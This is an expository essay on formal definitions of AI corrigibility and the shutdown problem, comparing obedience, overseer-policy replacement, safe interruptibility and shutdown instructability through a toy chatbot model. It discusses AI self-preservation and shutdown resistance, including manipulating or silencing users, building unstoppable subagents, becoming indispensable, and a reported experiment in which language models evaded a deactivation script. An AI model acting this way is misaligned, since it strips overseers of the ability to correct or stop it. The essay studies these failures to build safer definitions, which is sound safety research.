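# Corrigibility definitions that must hold for every overseer policy

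## The shutdown problem and what an overseer policy is

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it goes along with attempts to correct it or turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* because they expected capable systems to lack this property by default. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on and keeping that goal than by letting someone stop it or rewrite it. A competent agent would therefore resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to fear death, and this would thwart programmers who had misstated its goal and wanted to fix it.

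In their informal account, a corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' efforts to change it or switch it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least reports the breakage. It also stays correctable as it modifies itself and builds new systems, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

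The formal part of the paper reduces all this to a single button. It looks for a utility function (a numerical score that the agent maximises) that meets five conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only subagents that also obey the button, and otherwise carry out its ordinary task. None of the functions tried in the paper met all five conditions.

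The problem has kept roughly that shape. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He speaks of a request because people can ask for shutdown without pressing anything. He also ties the demands to stated circumstances, and he drops the ban on causing a request, since an AI whose actions are leading to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. (Thorstad is a sceptic about much of this literature. He thinks the existing arguments that shutdown will be hard to secure, in the cases where a catastrophe is at stake, need a good deal more evidence and several extra premises about what the agents want.)

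This leaves open which requests the AI has to honour. A definition of corrigibility could cover only the requests that the AI's overseer will actually make. A stricter definition covers anything an overseer in that position might do, including things this particular overseer never would, and some formal definitions are this strict in at least one clause. Stating the stricter requirement precisely requires a model that includes the overseer.

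### The five variables

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supply such a model. Their shutdown problem contains two decisions by the AI with a human request in between:

- D1, the AI's first decision, which may influence the request;
- H, the request, where H=0 asks for shutdown and H=1 lets the AI continue;
- D2, the AI's second decision, whether to comply;
- S, the shutdown event, where S=0 means that the AI and any subagents have in fact shut down;
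- U, the human's utility.

Influence runs down the list, from D1 through H, D2 and S to U, though a particular shutdown problem may contain more variables and connections. Each variable other than the two decisions has a function that computes its value from other variables and some random noise. An AI policy supplies the rules for D1 and D2, each mapping what the AI observes at that point to an action. Once a policy is chosen, every variable can be computed from the noise, including the utility U.

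Carey and Everitt give two reasons for studying a single yes-or-no request, which is a narrow case. First, a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist later correction, so shutdown is the instruction to get right before any others. Second, one can treat a long interaction as a series of snapshots, where D2 is the decision at any given time t and D1 represents all the decisions before it.

In this model, U is the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level, and an AI policy is beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least 0. Soares and colleagues had used the same order of play (the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, the agent acts again), but without a variable for how well things go for the human. Their agent had one utility function for its ordinary task, which they assumed might be flawed, and another for shutdown. Including U makes it possible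 to ask whether obeying the button benefits the human.

The other precursor is the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in which a robot decides whether to let a human switch it off. Carey and Everitt point out that this game allowed only humans who choose rationally, or who err at random but still favour the better option. Their own model allows any rule for producing H. A definition that must hold for every overseer needs this freedom, because most of the overseers it covers do not choose sensibly.

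### Deciding to shut down and having shut down

It may look fussy to give D2 and S separate variables. An AI that decides to shut down has, one would think, shut down.

Subagents are the main reason to doubt that choosing "stop" at D2 shuts the system down. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If that software ignores the stop command, the machinery keeps running even after the AI willingly halts its own process. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that can open a new chat window and continue the conversation there. The switch can also be broken, so that the system keeps running even though D2 is "stop". Shutdown can also happen without that choice, since if an overseer unplugs a robot, S=0 whatever the robot chose at D2.

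A condition on D2 would therefore be too easy to meet, because an AI could use D1 to make its later compliance worthless and then comply. A condition on S also constrains D1, because S=0 by definition requires subagents to be shut down too. An AI that has built a shutdown-resistant subagent cannot meet that condition by switching off only itself. Soares and colleagues faced the same problem. In the simplest version of their framework, shutdown is a property of the agent's last action. Once they let the agent build successors, they had to make the shutdown score depend on the first action as well.

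It is much less clear what S=0 would mean for a real system than the notation suggests. Soares and colleagues asked whether an AI halfway through constructing a building should stop all its machinery at once, with people standing nearby, or first take down what it has built, which might keep parts of the AI active for days. They left these questions open. Carey and Everitt add the case of a system in charge of an electricity network, and suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that the AI stops influencing the world and responsibly hands back control. The formalism assumes some answer to these questions.

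The formal model also assumes that everyone can tell when H=0. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that deactivated them. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to keep answering in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the strengthened instructions also explained how to shut down. Some of the apparent disobedience may have come from an unclear request, but the formal model leaves no room for this, because H is either 0 or 1 and any failure to act on a 0 counts as disobedience.

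### A chatbot and six policies

Carey and Everitt describe a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Whether the user wants the conversation is a hidden variable L, equally likely to be 1 (wanted) or 0 (unwanted). The user's utility U is +1 if the chatbot runs when L=1, −1 if it runs when L=0, and 0 if it shuts down. With S=1 for running and S=0 for shutting down, U = S(2L − 1).

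The chatbot does not observe L. It first chooses how to treat the user, then sees the request and decides whether to run. In the published version, it can either leave the user alone, in which case the request is honest (H=L), or manipulate the user so that the request is reversed (H=1−L). It is useful to add a third move, in which the chatbot silences the user so that no shutdown request ever arrives and H=1 always. Whatever the chatbot decides at D2 takes effect, so the complications about broken switches and subagents do not arise.

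At D2 the chatbot can follow one of four rules: do what the request asks, do the opposite, run regardless of the request, or shut down regardless of the request. Three openings and four rules make twelve policies, and six of them are enough to distinguish the definitions of corrigibility.

| AI policy | Opening move | Request if L=1 / if L=0 | Outcome if L=1 / if L=0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
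| respect-obey | leaves the user alone | 1 / 0 | runs / off | ½(1) + ½(0) = 1/2 |
| invert-obey | inverts the request | 0 / 1 | off / runs | ½(0) + ½(−1) = −1/2 |
| invert-disobey | inverts the request | 0 / 1 | runs / off | ½(1) + ½(0) = 1/2 |
| silence-obey | silences the user | 1 / 1 | runs / runs | ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0 |
| silence-ignore | silences the user | 1 / 1 | runs / runs | ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0 |
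| always-off | leaves the user alone | 1 / 0 | off / off | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 |

The highest score a policy can get is 1/2, because the best available outcome is +1 with a user who welcomes the chatbot and 0 with one who doesn't. The lowest is −1/2, which invert-obey gets even though it complies with every request it receives.

Under invert-disobey (which Carey and Everitt call manipulate-invert), the chatbot inverts the user's request and then does the opposite of what the inverted request asks. It in effect recovers L from the inverted request, so the user gets exactly what they wanted, 1/2 in expectation, the same as under respect-obey. But the user cannot stop the chatbot by asking it to stop.

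Under both silence-obey and silence-ignore, the chatbot silences the user, receives H=1, and runs. The policies differ only in what the chatbot would do if it received H=0, which never happens under either policy.

Expected utility is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is in control, and not only in the toy example. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies a one-round off-switch game in which the AI and the human may each see only part of the situation. He proves that benefit and corrigibility are logically independent in this game. Some AI policies meet all of the Soares criteria that apply in a single round but leave the human with negative expected utility, while others violate the criteria but have positive expected utility. The chatbot example can also show the first half of this result. If the chatbot keeps respect-obey but its user always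 asks for the opposite of what they want, it runs exactly when it is unwelcome. Expected utility then falls from 1/2 to −1/2, although the AI has not changed.

### The overseer policy

The overseer policy changed in that last case. This policy is the function that maps what the overseer observes to a one-bit request. It determines the request in every situation the overseer could face, including those that never occur.

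For the chatbot's original user the function has two inputs, L and the chatbot's opening move, and one can write it out in full as six entries. Left alone, the user requests L. Under the inverting move the user requests 1−L. Under the silencing move the "request" is 1 whatever L is. ("Observes" has a thin sense here. It takes in anything that feeds into the request, and a manipulated user need not notice the manipulation.)

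Manipulation of this kind changes the request but not the overseer policy. The policy has the same six entries whether the chatbot behaves well or badly, and the chatbot's opening move only determines which of them apply. An AI might also influence which policy its overseer comes to have, but representing that would require a richer model.

The original user is also one of many possible users. Each of the six entries could be 0 or 1, which gives 64 deterministic overseer policies for even this small problem. Under one of them, the user asks for shutdown every time. Under another, the user asks for L however the chatbot behaves, and so can't be manipulated. A third belongs to the contrarian user with whom respect-obey did badly. A chatbot policy has an expected utility only with respect to a given user. For example, invert-obey, the worst policy in the table, scores 1/2 with the user who always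 asks for L.

In Carey and Everitt, this function is the one attached to H. They treat it as part of the AI's environment and do not model the human as a second player, because they want to study the AI's decision problem. Nayebi uses the term "overseer policy" for a function with much the same contents. In his game, it gives the probability that the human switches the AI off, given what the human sees, what the AI has told them and what the AI has done.

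### Three ways to ask what would happen

The question "Would the chatbot shut down if the user asked it to?" can be read in at least three ways, and for several of the six policies the answer depends on the reading.

The first is conditioning, written P(... | H=0). One runs the model as it is and keeps only the cases in which the user asked for shutdown. Since the request really occurred in these cases, they carry information about why it occurred. Under respect-obey, the chatbot was unwelcome in all of them, while under either inverting policy the user was glad of the company. Under the two silencing policies no cases remain, and P(... | H=0) is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

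The intervention do(H=0) sets H to 0 whether or not the request would have occurred, and leaves everything upstream unchanged. The user is still equally likely to welcome the chatbot or not, and the chatbot has made the same opening move. Only the consequences of the request change. The intervention distinguishes the silencing policies, because on receiving H=0 silence-obey shuts down and silence-ignore keeps running. It also imposes the request when the request makes no sense. Under respect-obey, do(H=0) turns the chatbot off even for users who welcome it, and expected utility drops from 1/2 to 0.

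Policy replacement means replacing the whole function that produces the overseer's request H with another function, written g^H, keeping the AI's policy fixed, and letting events run. Carey and Everitt require only that g^H not depend on anything downstream of the request. A replacement overseer can therefore respond to the chatbot's manipulation, but cannot base the request on whether the chatbot later complies with it.

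If the silencing policies face the immune user, for instance, the attempt at silencing fails and the user asks for shutdown exactly when L=0. Silence-obey then earns 1/2, while silence-ignore still earns 0. An overseer who always demands shutdown is also a replacement, and in this model is equivalent to do(H=0). Most replacements are more selective. A user might behave exactly like the original except when the chatbot tries to silence them, and then always ask for shutdown. Respect-obey would receive the same requests as before. Silence-obey would always shut down, and silence-ignore would keep talking.

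## Obedience to every possible overseer

With the AI's policy held fixed, the demand that an AI shut down when asked has three versions:

- on-distribution obedience: P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, so with the actual overseer the AI never keeps running after a shutdown request;
- obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, so the AI shuts down if something sets the request to shutdown, whether or not the overseer would have made it;
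- policy-level obedience: P(S≠0, H=0) = 0 under every g^H, so the AI is obedient on distribution whoever the overseer is.

Carey and Everitt define on-distribution obedience and obedience, and briefly note that obedience implies the on-distribution version. They don't define policy-level obedience, but their framework includes the replacement policies g^H needed to define it. The comparisons of the three versions below are short derivations from these definitions, not published theorems, unless a source is cited.

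### Requests that never come

Obedience implies on-distribution obedience because intervening to set H to 0 changes nothing in a run of the model (one setting of the random noise) where the actual overseer asks for shutdown, since H is already 0. This rule is called consistency in causal inference. An obedient AI is off in every run where H is set to 0, except for runs with total probability zero, so with the same exception it is off in every run where the actual overseer asks for shutdown.

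The reverse implication fails because of the silence-ignore chatbot, which silences its user and then keeps running regardless of what the user requests. Its user never asks for shutdown, so "asked and still running" has probability 0 and the chatbot is obedient on distribution. But it keeps talking under the intervention do(H=0), which makes the user ask for shutdown.

Of the chatbot's twelve policies, eight are obedient on distribution and six are obedient. If the chatbot leaves the user alone or inverts the request, a shutdown request arrives half the time and the two tests agree. If it silences the user, it passes the on-distribution test under any of its four rules for responding. In one of the two policies that pass only the on-distribution test, the chatbot silences the user, receives H=1, does the opposite and shuts down. This chatbot is always off, but it counts as disobedient because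 it would run if someone asked it to stop.

This gap can arise in any model where the AI can prevent a request from being made. In Nayebi's off-switch game, the human can answer ON or OFF only if the AI chooses to wait. If the AI disables the switch and acts, the human never answers. Nayebi restates obedience as the condition that, after an OFF, the world ends up with probability 1 in a set of shutdown states. But he defines that set to include every state that waiting followed by OFF can lead to, so the condition, read literally, is always met. The AI is instead constrained by a component of its utility that is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, with enough weight that the optimal policy always waits. This component does not depend on what the human would answer, so the AI waits for sensible and foolish overseers alike.

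A slightly erratic overseer would close the gap without any change to the AI. Suppose that in every situation the user has a small chance of hitting "stop" by accident, independent of everything else. Then an AI that would ignore a request in some situation has some chance of ignoring a real one, so P(S≠0, H=0) is above zero. The accidents must be possible in every situation, because an AI that ignores requests only at night is still obedient on distribution if its overseer asks only during the day.

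Why care about requests that never come? Carey and Everitt's answer is that people's values and behaviour can change. If the AI is occasionally disobedient, even off-distribution, then there are possible worlds in which the human suffers for failing to control it. (The difference also separates two proposed training objectives. By their analysis, utility indifference gives on-distribution obedience at best, while causal indifference can give obedience, both under strong assumptions.)

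### One overseer stands in for the rest

Policy-level obedience is equivalent to obedience if the AI cannot observe the overseer's policy. It looks much more demanding because it covers 64 deterministic users for the chatbot, most of them absurd, and would cover vastly more in a realistic model.

"Cannot observe" means that the policy affects the AI only through the request it produces. If a different overseer made the same request in a given run, the rest of the run would be unchanged. Carey and Everitt's framework builds this in, since the function that generates H is not one of the variables the AI can observe.

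Suppose an AI is obedient at the policy level. One of the overseers it might face always asks for shutdown. With this overseer, H=0 in every run, so the condition P(S≠0, H=0) = 0 becomes P(S≠0) = 0. This overseer is equivalent to do(H=0), so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, and the AI is obedient.

For the converse, take an obedient AI and any overseer whatsoever. In runs where this overseer doesn't ask for shutdown, there is nothing to disobey. In runs where the overseer does ask, H is already 0, setting it to 0 would change nothing, and the AI shuts down. That completes the proof. Carey and Everitt make nearly the same move inside a proof about non-obstruction, a condition that varies the human's goals along with the overseer policy. They observe that do(H=0) overrides g^H, so an AI that is obedient with one overseer is obedient with any other. (The last line of their derivation has a 0 where it needs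 a 1.)

Here are the six chatbot policies again, with the relevant probabilities. The last column gives the highest chance of a defied request among the 64 users.

| AI policy | P(S≠0, H=0), original user | P(S=0 \| do(H=0)) | Highest P(S≠0, H=0), any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| respect-obey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| invert-obey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| invert-disobey | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| silence-obey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| silence-ignore | 0 | 0 | 1 |
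| always-off | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each row the last two columns add up to 1, and this holds in general. Let δ be the probability that the AI keeps running under do(H=0). If the overseer always asks for shutdown, the AI defies the request with probability δ. No other overseer can face a higher probability of defiance, because whenever the AI defies a request, it would also keep running under do(H=0).

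When δ is small but not zero, this bound can still allow the AI to resist every shutdown request an overseer makes. Suppose the AI resists shutdown in one situation out of a thousand, and the overseer can recognise that situation. If the overseer asks for shutdown only then, the overall probability of resistance is 1/1000, but the AI resists every request.

Carey and Everitt construct a much milder overseer that still exposes a disobedient AI. They pick a situation in which the AI might ignore a request, have the overseer ask for shutdown there, and leave the rest of the overseer's policy unchanged. For silence-ignore, this means changing the entry for a silenced user who doesn't want to talk. Changing it from 1 to 0 raises the probability of a defied request from 0 to 1/2. Weakening "every overseer policy" to "every overseer policy that differs from the actual one in at most one situation"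 would therefore leave the requirement unchanged.

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires the AI to obey only in certain circumstances C, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. If C concerns only facts that the request cannot affect, such as whether a vehicle is moving, the equivalence still holds, since the same proof works on the runs in which C is true. But if C may include facts about the overseer's policy, such as whether the overseer is reasonable, the AI is allowed to ignore a whole class of overseers, and the guarantee no longer covers all of them.

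### When the AI can read the overseer's policy

Real systems may well have information about how their overseers decide. For instance, a company might publish its rules for switching a model off, and the model might read them.

We can represent this by adding a variable G for the overseer's policy and letting the AI see G before its first decision. Replacing the overseer then changes G, which can directly change the AI's behaviour, whereas the intervention do(H=0) leaves G unchanged. An overseer who always asks for shutdown is therefore no longer interchangeable with do(H=0), because the AI can see from G that the overseer has this policy.

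Obedience no longer implies policy-level obedience when the AI can see what kind of overseer it has. Suppose an AI builds an unstoppable subagent if it sees a strict overseer, meaning one who always asks for shutdown, and otherwise behaves impeccably. Its actual overseer is lenient. If the request is set to shutdown, everything stops, because the AI saw a lenient overseer and built no subagent, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If a strict overseer replaces the lenient one, the AI builds the subagent, which keeps running after the request arrives, so P(S≠0, H=0) = 1.

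Policy-level obedience doesn't imply obedience here either. An AI could ignore requests if it sees that its overseer would never make any, and obey every other overseer. This AI is obedient at the policy level, because the only overseer whose requests it would ignore makes none. But if that is its actual overseer, do(H=0) forces a request that the AI ignores, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0.

The AI with the subagent is more alarming because it resists exactly those people who would use the off switch. The other AI does no harm as long as what it has read about its overseer is true. It becomes dangerous if the overseer later changes their mind or someone else takes over the controls.

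A stronger condition rules out both. Require P(S=0 | do(G=g), do(H=0)) = 1 for every overseer policy g, so that the AI must shut down on request whichever policy it sees, even one that would never produce the request. This implies obedience (take g to be the actual policy), and it implies policy-level obedience by the consistency argument, applied to each g in turn. It is stronger than the two combined. An AI that would ignore requests on seeing an overseer who never asks, but whose actual overseer asks now and then, is obedient and obedient at the policy level, and it still fails this test. (An AI that could influence G would have a further option, which is to bring about an overseer who never asks, and preventing that takes other remedies.)

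### Many chances to ask

An overseer usually has more than one chance to turn an AI off. Suppose the overseer makes a request H_t at each of T steps, based on everything observed so far, and that shutdown is final. The AI sees the earlier requests, which are evidence about the overseer's policy, so some of the problems with readable policies recur even if the AI can't learn about its overseer in any other way.

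Suppose an AI obeys every request during its first ten steps, then builds an unstoppable subagent if it is still on. Its actual overseer always turns it off at step 5. If one checks the AI snapshot by snapshot, as Carey and Everitt suggest, it is obedient every time, because it does as asked up to step 5 and is off after that. But an overseer who first asked it to stop at step 12 would find that it won't.

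This AI fails policy-level obedience, because the definition covers the patient overseer. The definition again has a simpler equivalent if the AI learns about the overseer only through the requests. In that case, the AI is obedient at the policy level exactly when it obeys along every history that some fixed sequence of requests can produce.

The proof follows the one-step pattern. A fixed sequence of requests is itself an overseer policy (that of someone who watches the clock and nothing else), so policy-level obedience covers it. In the other direction, suppose some overseer meets defiance in a given run. In that run the overseer's requests form some particular sequence. By consistency, an overseer who had fixed the same sequence in advance would have met the same defiance in the same run. If each fixed sequence leads to defiance with probability zero, then so does the whole collection,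 because there are only finitely many sequences. (Without a last step there are still only countably many finite sequences, which is enough.)

Because shutdown is final, most of the sequences are redundant. For each step n, we only need to check what happens if the overseer first asks for shutdown at n and lets the AI run until then. That makes T checks instead of 2^T. If people can restart the AI, or if requests can carry other instructions, many more histories have to be checked.

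The reduction needs the probability of obedience to be exactly 1. If an AI becomes unresponsive for one step, picked at random from a hundred, an overseer who decides in advance when to ask will hit that step with probability 1/100. But an overseer who can see the AI's behavior might ask at that very step because it looks suspicious, and the AI will then certainly disobey. When there is only one step, no overseer can do worse than one who always asks, but over many steps an observant overseer can do much worse than any fixed sequence of requests would suggest.

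Some definitions are looser about timing. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of not resisting shutdown that lets an agent delay, and even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. An AI that receives a request at step 3 and complies at step 10 could meet that standard, even though it disobeyed at every step from 3 to 9 and may have had time to do what the overseer wanted to prevent.

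A guarantee about expected utility can hold for every fixed request and still fail for some overseer policy, even in a one-step problem. Under respect-obey, if the request is fixed at 0, the chatbot is off and scores 0. If the request is fixed at 1, the chatbot always runs and scores +1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages 0. Respect-obey is therefore beneficial under either fixed request. But it scores −1/2 on average with the contrarian user, who asks for the opposite of what they want and so matches the worst request to each situation, which no fixed request can do. Defiance either happens or doesn't in a given run, so one can rule it out run by run, whereas expected utility is an average over runs and depends on which requests go with which situations.

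### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an earlier guarantee that holds whatever the interruptions. It covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it indoors, for a reward of 0. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its task learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

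Their solution leaves the environment alone and overrides the agent. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which gives the probability, based on the history so far, that the agent should be interrupted;
- a policy π^INT, which the agent must follow during an interruption (stopping all motion, for example);
- a sequence of numbers θ_t between 0 and 1, which scale the probability of interruption at each step.

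At step t the agent follows π^INT with probability θ_t·I, and its ordinary policy otherwise. The ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π^INT, there is some sequence θ_t tending to 1 with which the agent still learns to act optimally. "Optimally" means that, from the situations the interrupted agent reaches, its ordinary policy would in the limit do as well as the best possible policy if no more interruptions followed. The strong version requires the shortfall to tend to zero, and the weak version requires only the average shortfall to tend to zero. Either version must hold in every environment in the class being considered.

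So the definition covers all I and all π^INT, but only some θ. It doesn't range over overseer policies, and Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading I as one. I and θ belong to the agent and give the probability that it is interrupted once somebody has pressed the button. The person pressing the button is part of the environment, so the guarantee covers different overseers only as far as the chosen class of environments includes them.

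The content of the guarantee differs from obedience as well. The override itself produces compliance, and safe interruptibility concerns the side effects of the override on learning. It even tolerates some failures to stop, because an agent that people interrupt too reliably may never explore enough to learn its task. For an idealised agent that copes with every computable deterministic environment, Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version with θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t+1). With natural logarithms, a button press at step 1,000 would then fail about 14% of the time, even where I = 1, and one at step 1,000,000 about 7% of the time. Obedience permits no failures at any step. (They leave open whether θ_t could grow faster.)

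The definition does exclude learning to avoid the button. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that can collect a reward of 0.9 per step forever by staying in one state, or 1 per step by also visiting a second state, where an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, visiting the second state is worth 2 in total and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, visiting the second state is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

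Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, can have this problem because it learns from the actions the agent takes, including forced ones. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, avoids it under the usual conditions for convergence because it evaluates each situation by the best available next action. A small change fixes Sarsa by having it update, during an interruption, with an action drawn from the ordinary policy instead of the forced one.

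These results do not cover interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour's pause every night at 2am. In such cases the agent should prepare for the interruption as well as tolerate it, and Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this may need a completely different solution.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that their approach works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. He defines an agent's goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal would survive any update sent through the proper channels never changes which actions are optimal. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if the optimal actions stay the same however one alters what happens when such an update goes through. Interruptibility is thus another "for all" condition, this time over the consequences of an update. Like safe interruptibility,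 it constrains what the agent has reason to do about interruptions and makes no reference to the people sending them.

### Invert-obey

Invert-obey shows the weakness of obedience most clearly. It reverses its user's request and then complies. Because it shuts down whenever H=0, it is obedient on distribution, under intervention and with all 64 users, but it still scores −1/2 with the original user.

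A user who wants this chatbot gone ends up with one that keeps talking. Whether that counts as disobedience depends on what H stands for. Suppose the chatbot inverts the request by swapping the labels on two buttons. It obeys H if H is the signal that arrives, but if H is what the user was trying to say before reaching for a button, the chatbot defies H half the time, and obedience fails. Defining H as the intended message therefore makes tampering with the message count as disobedience. The same is true of silence-obey if silencing means cutting off the user's microphone.

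This doesn't help if the chatbot changes what the user wants. Suppose it persuades a user who wants to leave to stay for another hour, and one who is happy to stay to leave. Each user then sincerely makes the inverted request, and the chatbot hasn't defied any earlier one. The harm occurs at D1, where obedience requires only that the AI keep itself and its subagents able to stop.

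## Shutdown instructability: adding vigilance and caution to obedience

Invert-obey satisfies every version of obedience because it does its damage before the human requests shutdown. Carey and Everitt add two conditions to handle such cases. Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown when shutdown would be better, and caution limits how much worse off shutdown may leave the human. They call an AI policy shutdown instructable if it meets all three conditions, and they prove that every such policy is beneficial.

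Let pa^H be everything the overseer observes before making the request. For the chatbot's user, this is L (whether the user wants the conversation) and the chatbot's opening move. Let U_{S=0} be the utility the human would get if an intervention set S to 0, so that the AI shut down regardless of what it had decided, and left everything upstream of the shutdown event unchanged. The superscript π means that the AI follows policy π.

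The human is vigilant (Definition 4) if

E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0.

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, given their observations, shutdown is better in expectation than what the AI is actually going to do. They may also ask when there is no need. The variable C is 0 in runs where the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise.

A policy π is shutdown instructable (Definition 5) if it

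- is obedient: P^π(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1;
- ensures vigilance: P^π(C=0) = 1;
- is cautious: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

A policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and is obedient on distribution, P^π(S≠0, H=0) = 0. (The superscript π is left out from here on.)

### What the overseer has to know

The definition of vigilance compares two expected utilities and checks the human's request against the result, without mentioning the human's attention or beliefs. Both utilities come from the model, given the AI's actual policy (including what it would do later) and what the human actually sees. A user who asks for shutdown because of a horoscope is therefore vigilant as long as they make the request whenever it is needed.

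Carey and Everitt point out that an overseer who always asks for shutdown is vigilant with any AI and any amount of information. Such an overseer gives up whatever good the AI could have done. Carey and Everitt add that knowing more about the AI's future behaviour helps a human be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

A human who knows less can also make fewer shutdown requests, but for a worse reason. Suppose an AI's plan is worth +1 nine times out of ten and −5 otherwise, while shutdown is worth 0. To be vigilant, a human who can recognise the bad cases has to ask for shutdown in each of them, and with an obedient AI gets an average of 0.9(1) + 0.1(0) = 0.9. A human who can't tell the cases apart expects 0.9(1) + 0.1(−5) = 0.4 from the plan, which is better than shutdown. This human can be vigilant without ever asking for shutdown, even though one plan in ten goes badly. An AI could therefore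 hide the bad cases and still ensure vigilance.

The comparison also depends on the human's own request, because E[U | pa^H] is the value of what will happen given how this human responds. In invert-disobey, this has an odd result. When the chatbot is unwelcome, the user inverts their request and asks it to continue, but the chatbot disobeys and switches itself off. The user gets exactly what shutdown would have given them, so vigilance doesn't require them to request shutdown, and they count as vigilant despite asking for the wrong thing.

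Nayebi restates vigilance for his off-switch game in a way that avoids this. He compares the value of letting the AI's proposed action go ahead with the value of shutdown, regardless of how the human is about to reply. The user of invert-disobey is not vigilant by that standard. The two versions agree for an AI that stops when told to stop and runs when told to run.

### Removing one clause at a time

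If obedience were not required, an AI could defy a vigilant human. One of the chatbot's twelve policies is to leave the user alone and then do the opposite of what the user requests. The user makes the right request every time, but the chatbot runs exactly when the user doesn't want it to, so the expected utility is ½(0) + ½(−1) = −1/2.

Without the vigilance requirement, invert-obey would satisfy the definition. It is obedient, and it is cautious because a chatbot that is off always gives its user a utility of 0. But when L=0, the chatbot is about to run, which would give the user a utility of −1, and the user's request is 1. The user is therefore vigilant only half the time, and P(C=0) = 1/2. Silence-obey fails in the same way, since a silenced user who wants the chatbot shut down doesn't ask for it. The definition excludes both policies without mentioning manipulation, because it requires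 the user's request to be right.

Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt describe this loophole in general terms. In a numerical example, an AI takes over a firm's accounts and makes them unreadable to anyone else. The owner knows this, and also knows that the AI overcharges the firm by 3 while it runs, but that stopping it would cost the firm 10 because the records would be lost.

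Since −3 is better than −10, a vigilant owner need not ask for shutdown. The AI is obedient because it would comply at once if the owner did ask. It hasn't deceived anyone, and the firm is still at −3. Caution excludes this AI because E[U_{S=0}] = −10.

Carey and Everitt describe caution as meaning that the AI can always be shut down without disutility, but their formula requires this only on average across the situations that might arise. Suppose that shutting down the accounting AI would be worth +10 to the firm in a good year and −10 in a bad one, and that both are equally likely. The average is 0, so the AI counts as cautious, but in a bad year the owner still can't shut it down without harming the firm.

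Whether an AI is cautious also depends on which level of utility counts as zero. Carey and Everitt allow any level to be neutral, since adding a constant to U only shifts the scale. That shift can change whether an AI is cautious or beneficial, but not whether it is obedient or vigilant. Suppose a patient's utility would be −5 with no AI involved. An AI that helps while it is on and leaves no trace when it is off then fails caution, but it passes if zero is set at the patient's condition without the AI.

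### Which overseers each clause covers

Of the three conditions, only obedience extends beyond the actual overseer. If an AI that can't observe the overseer's policy is obedient with one overseer, it is obedient with every overseer. P(C=0) depends on the function that the actual overseer uses, and caution concerns the actual environment and how the AI's earlier decisions have left it. Carey and Everitt therefore call shutdown instructability a joint property of the agent and the human, which holds only for a particular human and interaction.

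Whether respect-obey is shutdown instructable depends on the user. It is obedient under all 64 possible user policies, and it is also cautious under all of them because shutdown is always worth 0. Vigilance depends only on what the user requests when the chatbot leaves them alone and they don't want to talk. In 32 of the policies this request is 0, and the user is vigilant. In the other 32 it is 1, so the chatbot runs when unwelcome and respect-obey is not shutdown instructable.

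Changing the user can also make an AI shutdown instructable. Silence-obey is not shutdown instructable with the original user, but it is with the immune user. The immune user always requests L, so the chatbot fails to silence them.

Requiring vigilance with every possible overseer as well would strengthen the definition, but some possible overseers never ask for shutdown. With such an overseer, vigilance holds only if the AI's conduct is never worse than shutdown in any situation the overseer can distinguish. The AI would have to achieve this without the help of a shutdown request, and an AI that could do so would have little need for a shutdown button. The chatbot learns about L only through the request, so the only obedient policies that ensure vigilance with all 64 users are those that shut down every time.

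*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) summarizes the result as requiring the AI to be obedient and cautious "while the overseer is vigilant". Definition 5, however, places all three conditions on the AI, which must *ensure* vigilance. The difference matters when what the human notices depends on what the AI does. For example, a user who has lost track of time might ask a chatbot to stop only if it mentions that three hours have passed. The chatbot can then ensure vigilance only by mentioning the time. If the user is naturally alert, it can ensure vigilance without doing anything.

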